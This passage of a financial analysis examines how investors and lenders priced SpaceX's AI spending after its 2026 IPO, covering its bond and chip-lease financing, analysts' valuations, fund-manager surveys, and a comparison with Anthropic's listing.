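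AI spending's true contribution was probably larger. By 31 July the shares had already fallen $103 from the record, and some of the sellers must have been worried about AI budgets, as investors in other technology companies were that month. But in the same weeks the post-IPO surge ended, investors faced the prospect of nearly a billion newly tradable shares, and Starship ran into trouble. Because these influences overlapped, an event study cannot separate them, and any figure for AI spending's share of the July slump would be a guess.

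Buyers in the offering had lost only $3 a share, less than the price moved on 4 December alone. The shares had fallen to about $108 in the summer but were back near $135, even though billions of shares had become available to sell and investors had learned that SpaceX was spending much more on AI than analysts had forecast. By December, however, SpaceX's AI revenue was three times what it had been in the spring quarter, so a price near $135 meant that investors were willing to pay no more for a considerably larger business.

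## What lenders charged and what they resisted

In June, eleven days after its shares began trading, SpaceX borrowed $25 billion in the bond market. In November it arranged about $43 billion more to pay for AI chips. Lenders charged more in November than in June, even though the AI segment had become profitable in between. They also tried to stop SpaceX from launching the chips into orbit.

### Why lenders see the same company differently

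Someone who lends SpaceX $100 for ten years at 5.875% receives $5.875 a year and gets the $100 back at the end, whether the company is then worth $2 trillion or $10 trillion. If SpaceX fails, the lender may lose most of the $100. "The equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't," Grant Nachman of Shorecliff Asset Management said in a Bloomberg article carried by Treasury & Risk (2026).

Interest rates therefore say more about the risk of failure than share prices do. The usual measure is the credit spread, the extra interest a borrower pays above government bonds of the same length. SpaceX's ten-year bonds paid a spread of 1.4 percentage points. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, the spread would cover their average losses as long as:

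yearly chance of default × 60% = 1.4%

That implies a default risk of about 2.3% a year. Lenders probably thought the true risk was lower, because part of any spread compensates them for uncertainty and for holding debt that is harder to sell than a government's.

### Ratings that rested on Starlink

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay. On 18 June, Moody's rated SpaceX Baa1, Fitch BBB+ and S&P BBB, Reuters reported. All three grades are in the lower part of "investment grade", the range that cautious lenders such as insurers prefer. Moody's also gave the chip maker Nvidia a Baa1 when it first rated the company almost a decade ago, but by then Nvidia had been public for 16 years and had more than $1 billion of spare cash flow, according to a Bloomberg article in Advisor Perspectives (2026). SpaceX had been public for less than a week and was burning cash.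 Its 2025 shortfall after capital expenditure was $14.1 billion, up from $5.4 billion in 2024, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026).

The rating agencies relied heavily on the satellite business. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, explained that Moody's assessed SpaceX under its method for telecoms companies because Starlink brought in most of the revenue and earnings. Moody's treated the AI programme as a limit on the rating. By the third quarter, the AI segment was bringing in just over half of SpaceX's revenue, so one reason for using the telecoms method no longer applied, though Starlink still earned most of the operating profit.

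AI contracts also helped the rating. Google had agreed to pay SpaceX $30 billion for computing power until mid-2029, and Anthropic about $45 billion. Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights, quoted by Treasury & Risk (2026), thought these contracts alone would probably have earned SpaceX a high-grade rating. That seems optimistic, given that Anthropic could cancel on 90 days' notice.

### The June bonds

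SpaceX sold five sets of bonds on 23 June. The amounts and rates come from the company's announcement (SpaceX, 2026), and the yearly interest is calculated from them.

| Due | Amount | Interest rate | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $7.0 billion | 5.350% | $375 million |
| 2033 | $6.0 billion | 5.650% | $339 million |
| 2036 | $6.0 billion | 5.875% | $353 million |
| 2046 | $2.5 billion | 6.600% | $165 million |
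| 2056 | $3.5 billion | 6.650% | $233 million |
| Total | $25.0 billion | 5.86% on average | $1.46 billion |

Orders peaked at almost $90 billion and fell to $73 billion by the time SpaceX set the final terms, Treasury & Risk reports. Some investors probably dropped out because the terms became less generous. The banks first offered the 30-year bonds at about 2 percentage points above government bonds, then sold them at 1.75. Final orders were just under three times the amount on sale, compared with an average of about four times for investment-grade deals in 2026. Demand was strongest for the five-year bonds, whose buyers wait the least time for repayment. The ten-year bonds' spread over government bonds was about 0.4 percentage points wider than the average for borrowers with similar ratings.

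The price of the bonds fell after the sale, and within two days buyers had lost about $305 million relative to government bonds, according to *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation* (Lane, 2026). Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management blamed the fall in SpaceX's shares, the increase in the size of the sale from $20 billion, and uncertainty about how to price such an unusual company. The share price matters to lenders because a company with valuable shares can sell more of them to pay its debts.

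### What the money replaced

SpaceX owed $29.1 billion at the end of March and had $15.85 billion in cash. Most of the debt was a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan to fund the company until it found permanent funding. SpaceX said it would use the bond money to repay that loan in full and keep the rest for general purposes. If its other debts did not change, it owed about $34 billion afterwards. With the IPO money, it had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, according to its second-quarter letter to shareholders, so it could have repaid everything and still had about $66 billion.

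The bridge loan had replaced high-risk "junk" debt owed by X and xAI. The Next Web's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale* puts the loan's interest rate at about 4.5%, roughly half the rate on the old debt. This implies X and xAI had been paying about 9%. The new bonds pay an average of 5.9%. Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* reports that the yearly interest bill fell from $1.8 billion to $1.5 billion even though the debt had grown.

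X and xAI were much the same businesses before and after the merger, but lenders charged about 3 percentage points less once a profitable satellite company backed the debt. This is some of the clearest evidence that Starlink, rather than the appeal of AI, made the spending easy to fund. Part of the old debt dated from Musk's purchase of Twitter, so the earlier 9% rate did not reflect AI risk alone. Still, the comparison suggests that an AI company without such a parent would have to pay considerably more to borrow than SpaceX did.

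### One percentage point against one quarter's spending

Suppose lenders had disliked the AI spending enough to charge SpaceX another full percentage point on the June bonds:

1% × $25 billion = $250 million a year

The AI segment's capital expenditure was $16.44 billion in the third quarter, or about $179 million a day. A year's extra interest would have paid for less than a day and a half of that spending. If lenders had refused to lend at all, SpaceX would have had to find $25 billion elsewhere, a hundred times the year's extra interest.

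For a company spending this fast, access to credit therefore matters far more than the interest rate. A wider spread shows that lenders are worried but does little to restrain the spending. Lenders who want to restrain it have to set conditions or limit how much they lend. The interest rate would matter more if the debt grew, because one percentage point on $400 billion costs $4 billion a year.

### What other companies paid

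Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds a week before SpaceX and drew as much as $85 billion of orders. Its bonds due in 2046 pay 5.55% and those due in 2056 pay 5.625%, about one percentage point less than SpaceX paid for the same maturities. Intel, a chip maker with a rating similar to SpaceX's, is a closer comparison than Nvidia, which earns its money from other companies' AI spending. Quartz (2026) reports that SpaceX's ten-year spread was about half a percentage point wider than Intel's.

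Lenders distinguished between heavy spenders on data centres that could pay from existing profits and those that could not. Lane reports that spreads narrowed on long-term bonds that Google's parent Alphabet had sold in February, while spreads on new bonds from the software company Oracle widened soon after the sale, as SpaceX's did. The rating agency KBRA found that six of seven large AI spenders kept their debts, including leases, below 1.5 times yearly earnings before depreciation, although the group had about $3.2 trillion of commitments. On a rough version of that measure, SpaceX's debt at the end of March was 4.4 times its 2025 adjusted EBITDA.

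Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, called the company "the in-betweener" of AI spending, between giants such as Google and Meta and start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The interest rates fit that description, as lenders treated SpaceX as safer than xAI had been alone but riskier than companies with large, steady profits.

### The November chip financing

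On 6 October the Financial Times reported that SpaceX was in talks to borrow about $40 billion for Nvidia chips, including about $10 billion in bank loans (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). By 26 October Musk was saying that the company had closed $40 billion of debt, most of it callable, meaning the borrower may repay it early (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt*). His claim was at least partly premature, because SpaceX sold more than $30 billion of the debt to large investors on 19 November.

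SpaceX did not borrow this money directly. Morales (2026) explains in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* that a separate company buys the chips and SpaceX makes quarterly payments to use them. The arrangement keeps the debt off SpaceX's balance sheet and helps protect its credit rating. Counting the whole $43 billion as borrowing would bring SpaceX's debts to about $77 billion, more than twice the June figure.

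Under the "hell or high water" lease, SpaceX has to keep paying for five years whatever happens, even if the chips become obsolete or customers such as Anthropic leave. The lenders passed most of the risk of a fall in demand for AI computing to SpaceX's shareholders, because the company would have to cover the payments from Starlink or from savings.

InternetUA's *Чи полетять чипи Nvidia в космос* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Ars Technica's account, gives the terms of the largest part, $25 billion of investment-grade bonds. The bonds mature in 2032, but SpaceX's payments return the principal in less than four years, which suits lenders because chips lose value quickly. In research on such deals, KBRA (2026) identified the central risk as customers being unwilling to pay an attractive price for the chips after the original contract, rather than the chips no longer working.

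Moody's rated the new bonds A3, one step above SpaceX's own rating, but buyers demanded a yield of about 8.3%, or 3.45 percentage points more than government bonds. SpaceX's ordinary bonds due in 2031 were yielding about 7.2% that day. The buyers therefore received 1.1 points more for debt that Moody's considered safer, a premium of about $275 million a year on $25 billion. They may have wanted the premium because the structure was unfamiliar, the deal was large or SpaceX could repay early. Investors had committed more than $19 billion before the sale, including $4 billion from the bond manager Pimco, so the bonds did not lack buyers at that yield.

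The ordinary bonds had also become much cheaper. SpaceX issued the 2031 bonds in June at 5.35%, a spread of about one point over government bonds. The November figures imply a government bond yield of about 4.85% and a spread of about 2.35 points, so the premium lenders charged for SpaceX's risk had more than doubled. Anyone who bought the 2031 bonds in June had a paper loss of about 7% before interest, while buyers in the share offering were down only 2% in early December.

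Lenders may not have become more pessimistic about AI. The June bonds are unsecured, so their owners have no claim on particular assets, and in a default the new lenders would get the chips. Investors also knew that SpaceX would keep borrowing, and October had been a poor month for AI companies. But all these explanations stem from the scale of AI spending, by SpaceX or the industry, and the segment's first profit did not outweigh them.

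### Chips that lenders could not reclaim

The Financial Times was also the first to report that the lenders objected to SpaceX putting the chips into orbit, and *SpaceX Lenders Horrified at Elon’s Genius Idea* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises its story. The chips are collateral, which lenders can take and sell if the borrower stops paying. The lenders feared they would never recover any chips that SpaceX launched. They tried to prohibit launches, and an earlier draft of the agreement would have let them challenge a launch in court.

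Suppose SpaceX defaulted owing $30 billion, and lenders could sell the chips for $15 billion if they were on Earth. The lenders would lose $15 billion if the chips were in a Tennessee data centre and the full $30 billion if they were in orbit. With a 10% chance of default, launching the chips would raise the lenders' expected loss from $1.5 billion to $3 billion. Shareholders might reasonably take that gamble because they would keep the profits if orbital computing worked, while the lenders would receive the same 8.3% either way.

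SpaceX said it would use these chips on Earth, and Moody's said they would go to data centres in the United States. It is not publicly known whether the final agreement restricts the chips to Earth. The lenders still went ahead, so they objected to staking their collateral on data centres in space, not to AI spending in general. SpaceX had given its plan for such data centres as its main commercial reason for merging with xAI.

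### How much SpaceX may owe

Forecasts of SpaceX's debt vary widely. S&P expected the company to burn cash until 2030 and its borrowings to rise from close to zero in June, after subtracting cash and adding leases, to $132 billion in 2028. *SpaceX创纪录IPO后再发200亿美元债务*, a Wallstreetcn article by 李 that draws on Bloomberg, reports that analysts led by Timothy Horan at the investment bank Oppenheimer forecast that net debt (debt minus cash) would rise from about $13 billion to more than $400 billion by 2031. The $350 billion in The Information's June headline is a forecast, based on Goldman Sachs's figures, of the cash SpaceX would burn by 2030, not of its debt.

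In June, before SpaceX revealed how fast its AI spending was growing, Michael Leshock of KeyBanc Capital Markets estimated that the company would burn $28 billion in 2026. SpaceX spent $48 billion on capital expenditure in the first nine months of the year, and its business probably brought in less than $20 billion of cash, so it may have passed the full-year estimate by September.

At the June bonds' average rate, $400 billion of debt would cost about $23 billion a year in interest, roughly twice SpaceX's annualized third-quarter operating profit. Jim Fitzpatrick of the fund manager Allspring doubted that bond investors would lend nearly that much. He thought SpaceX would have to fund most of its spending by selling shares, because it could not borrow so much and remain investment grade. Yet Johnsen and SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told prospective investors before the IPO that the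 company would not sell shares again. If Fitzpatrick is right, SpaceX will have to break that promise or cut its plans. A second share sale would test shareholders' tolerance for AI losses after they had seen how the company used the $86 billion from the first.

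## Analysts' valuations and investor surveys

How much of the $135 offer price was for AI depends on what Starlink and the rockets were worth. AI and other distant projects made up about two-thirds of the price by Morningstar's figures, but AI could have made up none of it by the figures of Morgan Stanley, one of the banks that sold the shares. Surveys are less direct evidence. A record share of professional investors told Bank of America in 2026 that companies were investing too much, yet in October their preference for technology shares was the strongest since 2020.

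### Valuing Starlink first

The simplest way to estimate the price of AI is to value Starlink and see how much of the company's value is left. At the offer price SpaceX was worth roughly $1.8 trillion. Starlink's segment made an operating profit of $4.42 billion in 2025, so at 30 times that profit:

30 × $4.42 billion = $133 billion

$1,800 billion − $133 billion = $1,667 billion

AI and rockets would then account for 93% of the price. The table shows the same calculation with other multiples, and with the third-quarter profit of $2.37 billion multiplied by four.

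| Starlink's yearly operating profit | Multiple | Value of Starlink | Left for AI and rockets | Share of $1.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.42 billion (2025) | 30 | $133 billion | $1,667 billion | 93% |
| $4.42 billion (2025) | 100 | $442 billion | $1,358 billion | 75% |
| $9.48 billion (third quarter × 4) | 30 | $284 billion | $1,516 billion | 84% |
| $9.48 billion (third quarter × 4) | 100 | $948 billion | $852 billion | 47% |

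Investors pay high multiples for profits they expect to grow, and Starlink's operating profit rose by 120% in 2025, according to Tunguz (2026). A multiple of 30 on the 2025 figure is therefore probably too low. Evans (2026) reported in *SpaceX* that the Swiss bank UBS valued Starlink at 30 times earnings, but UBS based that valuation on forecasts for 2028.

The remainder includes cash and the rocket business as well as AI. Cash net of debt was about $80 billion after the IPO. UBS valued the rocket business at 24 times its 2028 revenue, and applying the same multiple to 2025 revenue gives about $98 billion. Subtracting both amounts lowers each percentage in the last column by about ten points.

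### Morningstar's three futures for AI

In the Morningstar report *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors*, Owens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) valued the shares at $63 four days before trading began. They used a discounted cash flow model, which forecasts the cash a business will generate and values later cash less because investors have to wait for it. They made one main forecast for the rockets and Starlink and three for AI, then weighted the AI forecasts by how likely they thought each was.

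| AI scenario | Probability | Data centres in orbit | Value of AI | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 7% | a fifth of computing capacity by 2040 | $1,370 billion | $96 billion |
| Minimum viable product | 50% | about 4% of capacity | $284 billion | $142 billion |
| No Go | 43% | SpaceX gives up around 2028 | −$82 billion | −$35 billion |
| Total | 100% | | | $203 billion |

The total comes to $16.50 a share, about a quarter of Morningstar's valuation. The rest of that valuation is $40 for the rockets and Starlink and $6 for cash minus debt.

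The value of AI depends mainly on the odds of success in orbit. Moving one percentage point of probability from the No Go scenario to Moonshot adds about $14.5 billion. To value the shares at $135, an investor would have to give Moonshot a 77% chance and rule out failure. These probabilities are judgements, and Morningstar's estimates changed within a week. Quartz (2026) had reported that the firm valued AI at $170 billion in its earlier model.

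Morningstar valued the AI business at $203 billion, but investors may have paid a very different amount for it. If Morningstar valued SpaceX's other businesses correctly, buyers at $135 a share paid $89 of that, or 66%, for AI and more distant projects such as a city on Mars. Morningstar's *Why We Think the SpaceX IPO Is Overvalued* gives those distant projects no value.

According to *Top analyst* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Keith Snyder of the research firm CFRA worked from the market price and reached a similar figure, attributing 71% of a $2 trillion valuation to AI. He could get near $2 trillion only by assuming "almost comical growth for AI".

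Morningstar has so far been too cautious about AI revenue, forecasting $15.7 billion for 2026 in all three scenarios. The segment took in $10.9 billion in the first nine months and would reach $18.5 billion for the year if the fourth quarter matched the third. Some of this revenue came from Cursor, which SpaceX had not yet bought when Morningstar made the forecast. After SpaceX agreed to the purchase, Morningstar's *SpaceX* raised the best case from $154 to $169 a share but lowered the overall estimate to $62, because SpaceX was paying with so many new shares.

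### An academic who tolerated the losses but not the price

Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University and is well known for valuing young companies, valued SpaceX at $1.22 trillion in *To Trillion(s) and Beyond*, before the company published its prospectus. He estimated each business's revenue and profit margin in 2036 and discounted the resulting cash flows at 8% a year. In 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions, the median value was $1.29 trillion, and the range included values of $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion.

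The prospectus changed Damodaran's view of AI considerably but hardly changed the total. In *Separating the wheat from the chaff in financial statements!* (2026), he doubled the AI revenue he expected, because SpaceX now seemed intent on selling to businesses. He also cut the operating margin, because of competition and the cost of running AI services:

before: $80 billion × 45% = $36 billion

after: $160 billion × 25% = $40 billion

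The profit is almost the same, but SpaceX would have to invest far more to earn it. Damodaran's new estimate for the whole company was $1.25 trillion to $1.35 trillion.

AI supplies about a quarter of the 2036 operating profit in this forecast, but probably a smaller share of the value because it needs so much investment. If Damodaran valued the other businesses correctly, AI accounted for at most about 45% of the offer price, well below the share that Morningstar's figures imply.

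Damodaran decided not to buy at the expected price, but he called it "both lazy and unconvincing" to reject SpaceX only because it was losing money. An investor who stayed away in June may therefore have been willing to fund AI losses, but not at $135 a share. Damodaran worried most that SpaceX would overestimate the AI market and keep spending after the mistake became clear, and that shareholders would be unable to stop Musk.

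He also said he would not short the shares even if their price rose further, because investor sentiment was too unpredictable. In Edward Miller's theory, optimists set the price of a stock when pessimists do not short it.

### The banks that sold the shares

According to *SpaceX stock falls back to earth* (Tully, 2026), 23 banks took part in the share sale, and Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, J.P. Morgan, Citigroup and Bank of America handled about 85% of it. The 23 banks together earned about $500 million. They could not publish research on SpaceX until 25 days after trading began, so most of their first reports came out on 7 July. Their price targets were all above the market price and ranged from $190 (Stifel) to $800 (Raymond James), with a median of $225.

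The banks' agreement is weak evidence of SpaceX's value. Jay Ritter told Tully that the analysts appeared to take the current price and add a large increase similar to everyone else's. Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026) notes that the same banks could expect fees for helping SpaceX raise the money it still needed. According to the data firm FactSet, 80% of the 21 analysts covering SpaceX recommended buying, but such ratings are common. A Bloomberg article in The Star, *SpaceX hailed as the next industrial platform* (2026), reports that 63% of all ratings on the 3,000 largest American companies were "buy" and only 4.2% were "sell".

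Morgan Stanley's report is more useful than the price targets alone because it values SpaceX's businesses separately. Evans reports that the bank's main estimate was $300 a share, roughly half from AI and half from satellites and rockets. That estimate was for a year or more ahead, and discounting the $150 for satellites and rockets by one year at 10% leaves about $136, just above the $135 offer price. An investor who accepted the bank's valuation of those businesses could therefore have bought at the offer price while thinking the AI business was worthless.

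That estimate depends on Morgan Stanley's forecast that revenue, which it put at $45 billion for 2026, would reach $319 billion by 2030 and $3.3 trillion a decade later, with AI services for businesses as the largest opportunity. Revenue would have to grow by 26% a year throughout the 2030s. In its likeliest scenario, Morningstar expected revenue of $510 billion in 2045. Even Morgan Stanley's pessimistic valuation, $75 a share, was above Morningstar's central estimate.

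Analysts disagreed almost as much about the value of SpaceX's older businesses as about its AI business. Morningstar's value for Starlink and the rockets together is about 120 times Starlink's 2025 operating profit, and Morgan Stanley's is about 440 times. Any estimate of what investors paid for AI depends on which valuation of the older businesses is used, and the share price can't settle which one is right.

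Valuing SpaceX's segments separately also treats them as more independent than they are. Cambridge Judge Business School lists four assumptions behind the $1.8 trillion valuation, including that Starship works cheaply and that computing in orbit succeeds. Computing in orbit depends on Starship working cheaply, and Starlink's growth depends on Starship too. If Starship failed, all three segments would lose value at once. RBC, which attributed much of SpaceX's value to AI, also relied on the company meeting its targets for computing in orbit, according to Sharecast News' *RBC Capital, Stifel and Morgan Stanley initiate coverage of SpaceX* (2026).

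Even the optimistic valuations depended on investors tolerating AI losses. Axios reports that Morgan Stanley expected SpaceX to need about $84 billion of outside money a year from 2027 to 2034, nearly the size of its IPO each year. The bank called SpaceX's ability to raise that money one of the greatest risks to its forecasts. Goldman Sachs expected SpaceX to borrow about $270 billion by 2030 and to stop burning cash at the end of that year, while Morgan Stanley didn't expect positive cash flow before 2035. If investors refuse to supply the money, the AI business can't grow large enough to justify either bank's price target.

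### The $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX encouraged investors to think on this scale. In its prospectus, it estimated its total addressable market, the yearly sales available if it won every possible customer, at $28.5 trillion and called it the largest in human history. According to Osmonbekov, AI makes up $26.5 trillion, or 93%, of that total, including $22.7 trillion for business software and services. The AI figure is roughly equal to the annual output of the American economy.

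Snyder told Osmonbekov that he had "absolutely no idea" how SpaceX had arrived at its $26.5 trillion estimate of the AI market and hoped most investors had given it little weight. Damodaran estimated the market for AI products and services at $3 trillion to $4 trillion. Ambitious revenue forecasts look modest when compared with a larger market. Damodaran's forecast of $160 billion in AI revenue is 0.6% of SpaceX's market estimate but 4% to 5% of his own. One percent of SpaceX's estimate would be $265 billion, about 14 times the company's total revenue in 2025.

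Grok also had only a small share of that market. Of its 117 million users, 1.6% paid for a Grok subscription, while about 5% of ChatGPT's users had paid in 2025. Ramp, which tracks businesses' use of AI, found that 3% of businesses used xAI's products, while 40% used OpenAI's and 40% used Anthropic's.

### Analysts expect spending to nearly triple

In October, analysts expected SpaceX's capital expenditure to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028, according to the Visible Alpha figures that Gerut reported. Starlink's segment would spend $22.8 billion of the 2028 total, leaving about $175 billion for AI and rockets. The analysts also expected SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, about four times what the IPO raised.

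The 2026 forecast is close to what SpaceX's first three quarters imply, but the 2028 figure is much less certain. Analysts' estimates of second-quarter spending were more than $5 billion too low only weeks before the company reported it.

These are estimates of what SpaceX will spend, and an analyst can expect a budget to triple while thinking the increase is a mistake. They are still relevant to investors' tolerance, because investors could see them in late October, when the shares traded above $135. Those who kept their shares then are unlikely to have believed that AI spending was near its peak.

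### What fund managers told Bank of America

Each month Bank of America (BofA) surveys professional investors about markets and their own portfolios. In May 2026 its panel had 200 members, and the 170 who answered the questions about global markets together managed $461 billion, according to the bank's report by Hartnett, Shelekhin and colleagues (2026). Since long before the AI boom, BofA has regularly asked whether companies in general are investing too much.

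In November 2025, investors who said companies were investing too much outnumbered those who said too little by 20 percentage points. The DESK's *Investor Demand* reports that this was the first time since 2005 that they had done so, and that BofA attributed the jump to the size and financing of AI spending. About 35% said companies were overinvesting in February 2026 (Bloomberg article in The Wealth Advisor, 2026), and 38% said so in November (John, 2026, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*). Both figures were records at the time.

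BofA's June survey closed the day before SpaceX began trading. investingLive (2026) reports that 56% of fund managers thought AI was in a "boom" and another 21% chose "euphoria". Many of the institutions that bought SpaceX shares probably shared these views, but BofA asked about AI as a whole rather than SpaceX.

The November survey of 169 managers was the most negative about AI spending. John reports that 52% expected at least one hyperscaler (a company with a vast network of data centres) to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to invest more, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). When BofA asked where a credit crisis was most likely to start, 38% named hyperscalers' bonds, the most common answer.

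A manager who expects executives to cut spending may still be willing to fund it. The 16% who want less investment are therefore better evidence of falling tolerance than the 52% who expect cuts.

### Why individuals said they would buy

The research firm kGrid surveyed 160 Americans who manage their own investments on 1 June. kGrid's *55% of US retail investors plan to buy SpaceX stock* (2026) reports how they classified the company:

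- 41% saw an aerospace and telecoms company
- 37% saw an equal mix of that and AI
- 13% saw an AI and computing company
- 9% were no longer sure

kGrid concluded that individuals weren't buying SpaceX's AI story. That goes too far, since half of those surveyed thought AI was at least an equal part of the company. The sample is also small. Even if kGrid had chosen people at random, the 13% could easily have been 8% or 18%. Still, few people seem to have thought of SpaceX mainly as an AI company, and those who didn't may have given its AI losses little thought.

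In another survey, investors who were buying SpaceX shares or considering it gave their reasons. Among those aged 18 to 34, 21% cited fear of missing out and 21% expected the price to rise, according to IFA Magazine's *One in four Gen Z and Millennial investors to buy SpaceX shares*. Among those aged 35 and over, 27% expected the price to rise, 25% trusted Musk's track record and 13% feared missing out. The trust in Musk supports the idea that his following helped sell the shares. The expectation of a higher price explains very little, because it is a reason to buy almost any share and could rest on AI, Starlink or the hope that someone else will pay more.

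### What investors said and what they did

Professional investors did not always invest in line with their worries. The Wealth Advisor reports that in February, when a record share said companies were overinvesting, managers were cutting their technology holdings, although the panel overall was the most bullish since 2021. In October, 45% expected an AI bubble in the following year. Yet the share of managers holding more technology stock than their benchmark, the index their clients judge them against, exceeded the share holding less by 37 percentage points, according to 金融界's *美银调查：超配科技股的基金经理比例升至37%，创逾六年来新高* (2026).

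A fund manager who thinks AI companies spend too much can still profit from that spending, for example by avoiding the companies building data centres and buying shares in the chip makers that supply them. In June, 80% of surveyed managers named chip makers' shares as the most crowded trade, the one they thought too many investors had already made. SpaceX is both a buyer and a supplier, since it buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. A manager who expects a bubble may still want to own the shares until it bursts, because clients tend to leave funds that miss a long rise.

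In November, fund managers' reported holdings again moved in line with their stated views. The margin by which managers favouring technology outnumbered those avoiding it fell from 37 percentage points to 12, the largest monthly drop since 2006. 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) explains that the margin is based on the number of managers, so the drop does not mean that technology fell from 37% to 12% of their portfolios. More managers still favoured technology than avoided it, and they kept only 3.6% of their assets in cash. They had become warier of AI companies but had not abandoned them. The survey relies on holdings that managers report themselves and covers the whole technology sector, so it can't show whether anyone sold SpaceX.

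Individuals' plans are harder to compare with their actions, because the available figures describe different people. In kGrid's survey, 58% of would-be buyers intended to keep the shares for at least a year, and 8% planned to sell quickly. But Evans reports that sales made up about 40% of customers' trades in SpaceX on the British platform interactive investor during the stock's first month. A few active traders could account for many of these sales, so most buyers may still have kept their shares.

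kGrid also found that 86% would use new money to buy SpaceX shares. Yet Axios' *SpaceX IPO tests depth of retail investors' pockets* (2026) reports that Tesla shares and bitcoin, both popular with individuals, did badly in early June, and that some observers suspected a connection with the IPO. If individuals were selling one Musk company to buy another, their orders for more than $100 billion of SpaceX shares partly reflected money that was already invested in Musk, and they had less left for the AI companies that planned to list next.

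## How other AI companies fared: Anthropic, OpenAI and earlier listings

Anthropic went public in November 2026, five months after SpaceX, and raised even more money. Its shares behaved much like SpaceX's at first, rising about a sixth on the first day and later falling below the offer price. But Anthropic had recently made an operating profit, and in the first half of the year it took in more cash than it spent, so its investors needed much less patience than SpaceX's. OpenAI, whose losses would have made it a better comparison, was still private in early December.

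### Plans that predated SpaceX's debut

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the SEC on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI did the same on 8 June. SpaceX shares did not start trading until 12 June, so the market's response to them can't have prompted either company to start preparing. But a confidential filing doesn't commit a company to listing, so both could watch how SpaceX shares performed while the SEC reviewed their accounts, and then decide when to sell.

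Opinions differed that month on how much money the stock market had for AI. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026) reported that some analysts thought going first could be decisive because investors might not want two big AI offerings at once. Analysts at Wedbush Securities were more hopeful and expected a flood of IPOs. A commentator named Rolfes, quoted by KEYT, thought the year's listings would be either the most important since the dot-com era or a very expensive lesson in believing stories over fundamentals.

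By late November SpaceX and Anthropic had together raised about $206 billion. Investors were therefore able to fund two enormous offerings within half a year, though they did not have to fund both at once.

In May, private investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. Anthropic therefore did not need to list for lack of private money, whereas the EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliott suspected that OpenAI did.

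### A company close to breaking even

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. The table gives its 2026 results in billions of dollars, mainly from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter revenue and operating loss are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Computing costs | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
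|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | – | about 3.4 | −1.67 | −13% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 144% | about 5.6 | +0.97 | 19% |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 47% | 9.86 | −0.57 | 15% |

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Over the first nine months, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion, or 4% of its revenue. SpaceX's AI segment lost twice its revenue in 2025, the last full year before SpaceX listed.

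Much larger losses appeared in the headlines. Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months. Most of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that the charge made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half.

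The charge on convertible notes grows as the company becomes more valuable. If a note converts into ten shares and the share price rises from $30 to $80, the note's value rises from $300 to $800, and the company records a $500 loss without paying anyone. An investor who bought the shares despite that loss did not show patience with losses, because the loss came from other investors' confidence in the company.

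Before the IPO, *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) also reported an $8 billion operating loss, taken from a draft prospectus that leaked in September. That figure is presumably for 2025, since the loss for the first half of 2026 was $693 million. If so, Anthropic's finances improved very quickly just before investors had to judge them.

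Anthropic blamed its return to an operating loss in the third quarter mainly on two items. It spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and recorded $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The donation charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

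The $5.0 billion is close to what SpaceX received from Anthropic that quarter, under leases that Anthropic could end on 90 days' notice. If much of the $5.0 billion was that rent, the payments that made SpaceX's AI segment profitable also pushed Anthropic into a loss.

### More cash coming in than going out

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash, and its capital expenditure was only $482 million, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. That left a surplus:

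$3.93 billion − $0.48 billion = $3.45 billion

SpaceX's AI segment used about $23 billion in the same six months. Part of the difference is that SpaceX buys its chips and pays upfront, while Anthropic mostly rents them and pays as it goes. But Anthropic's revenue had also grown to exceed its computing costs. According to Tully, revenue rose from less than 70 cents for each dollar of computing costs at the end of 2025 to more than $2 by the second quarter. The third-quarter figures give about $1.72, a decline that the expensive short-term capacity would explain.

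According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion on hand. The $10 billion difference is less than SpaceX's AI segment used in the second quarter of 2026.

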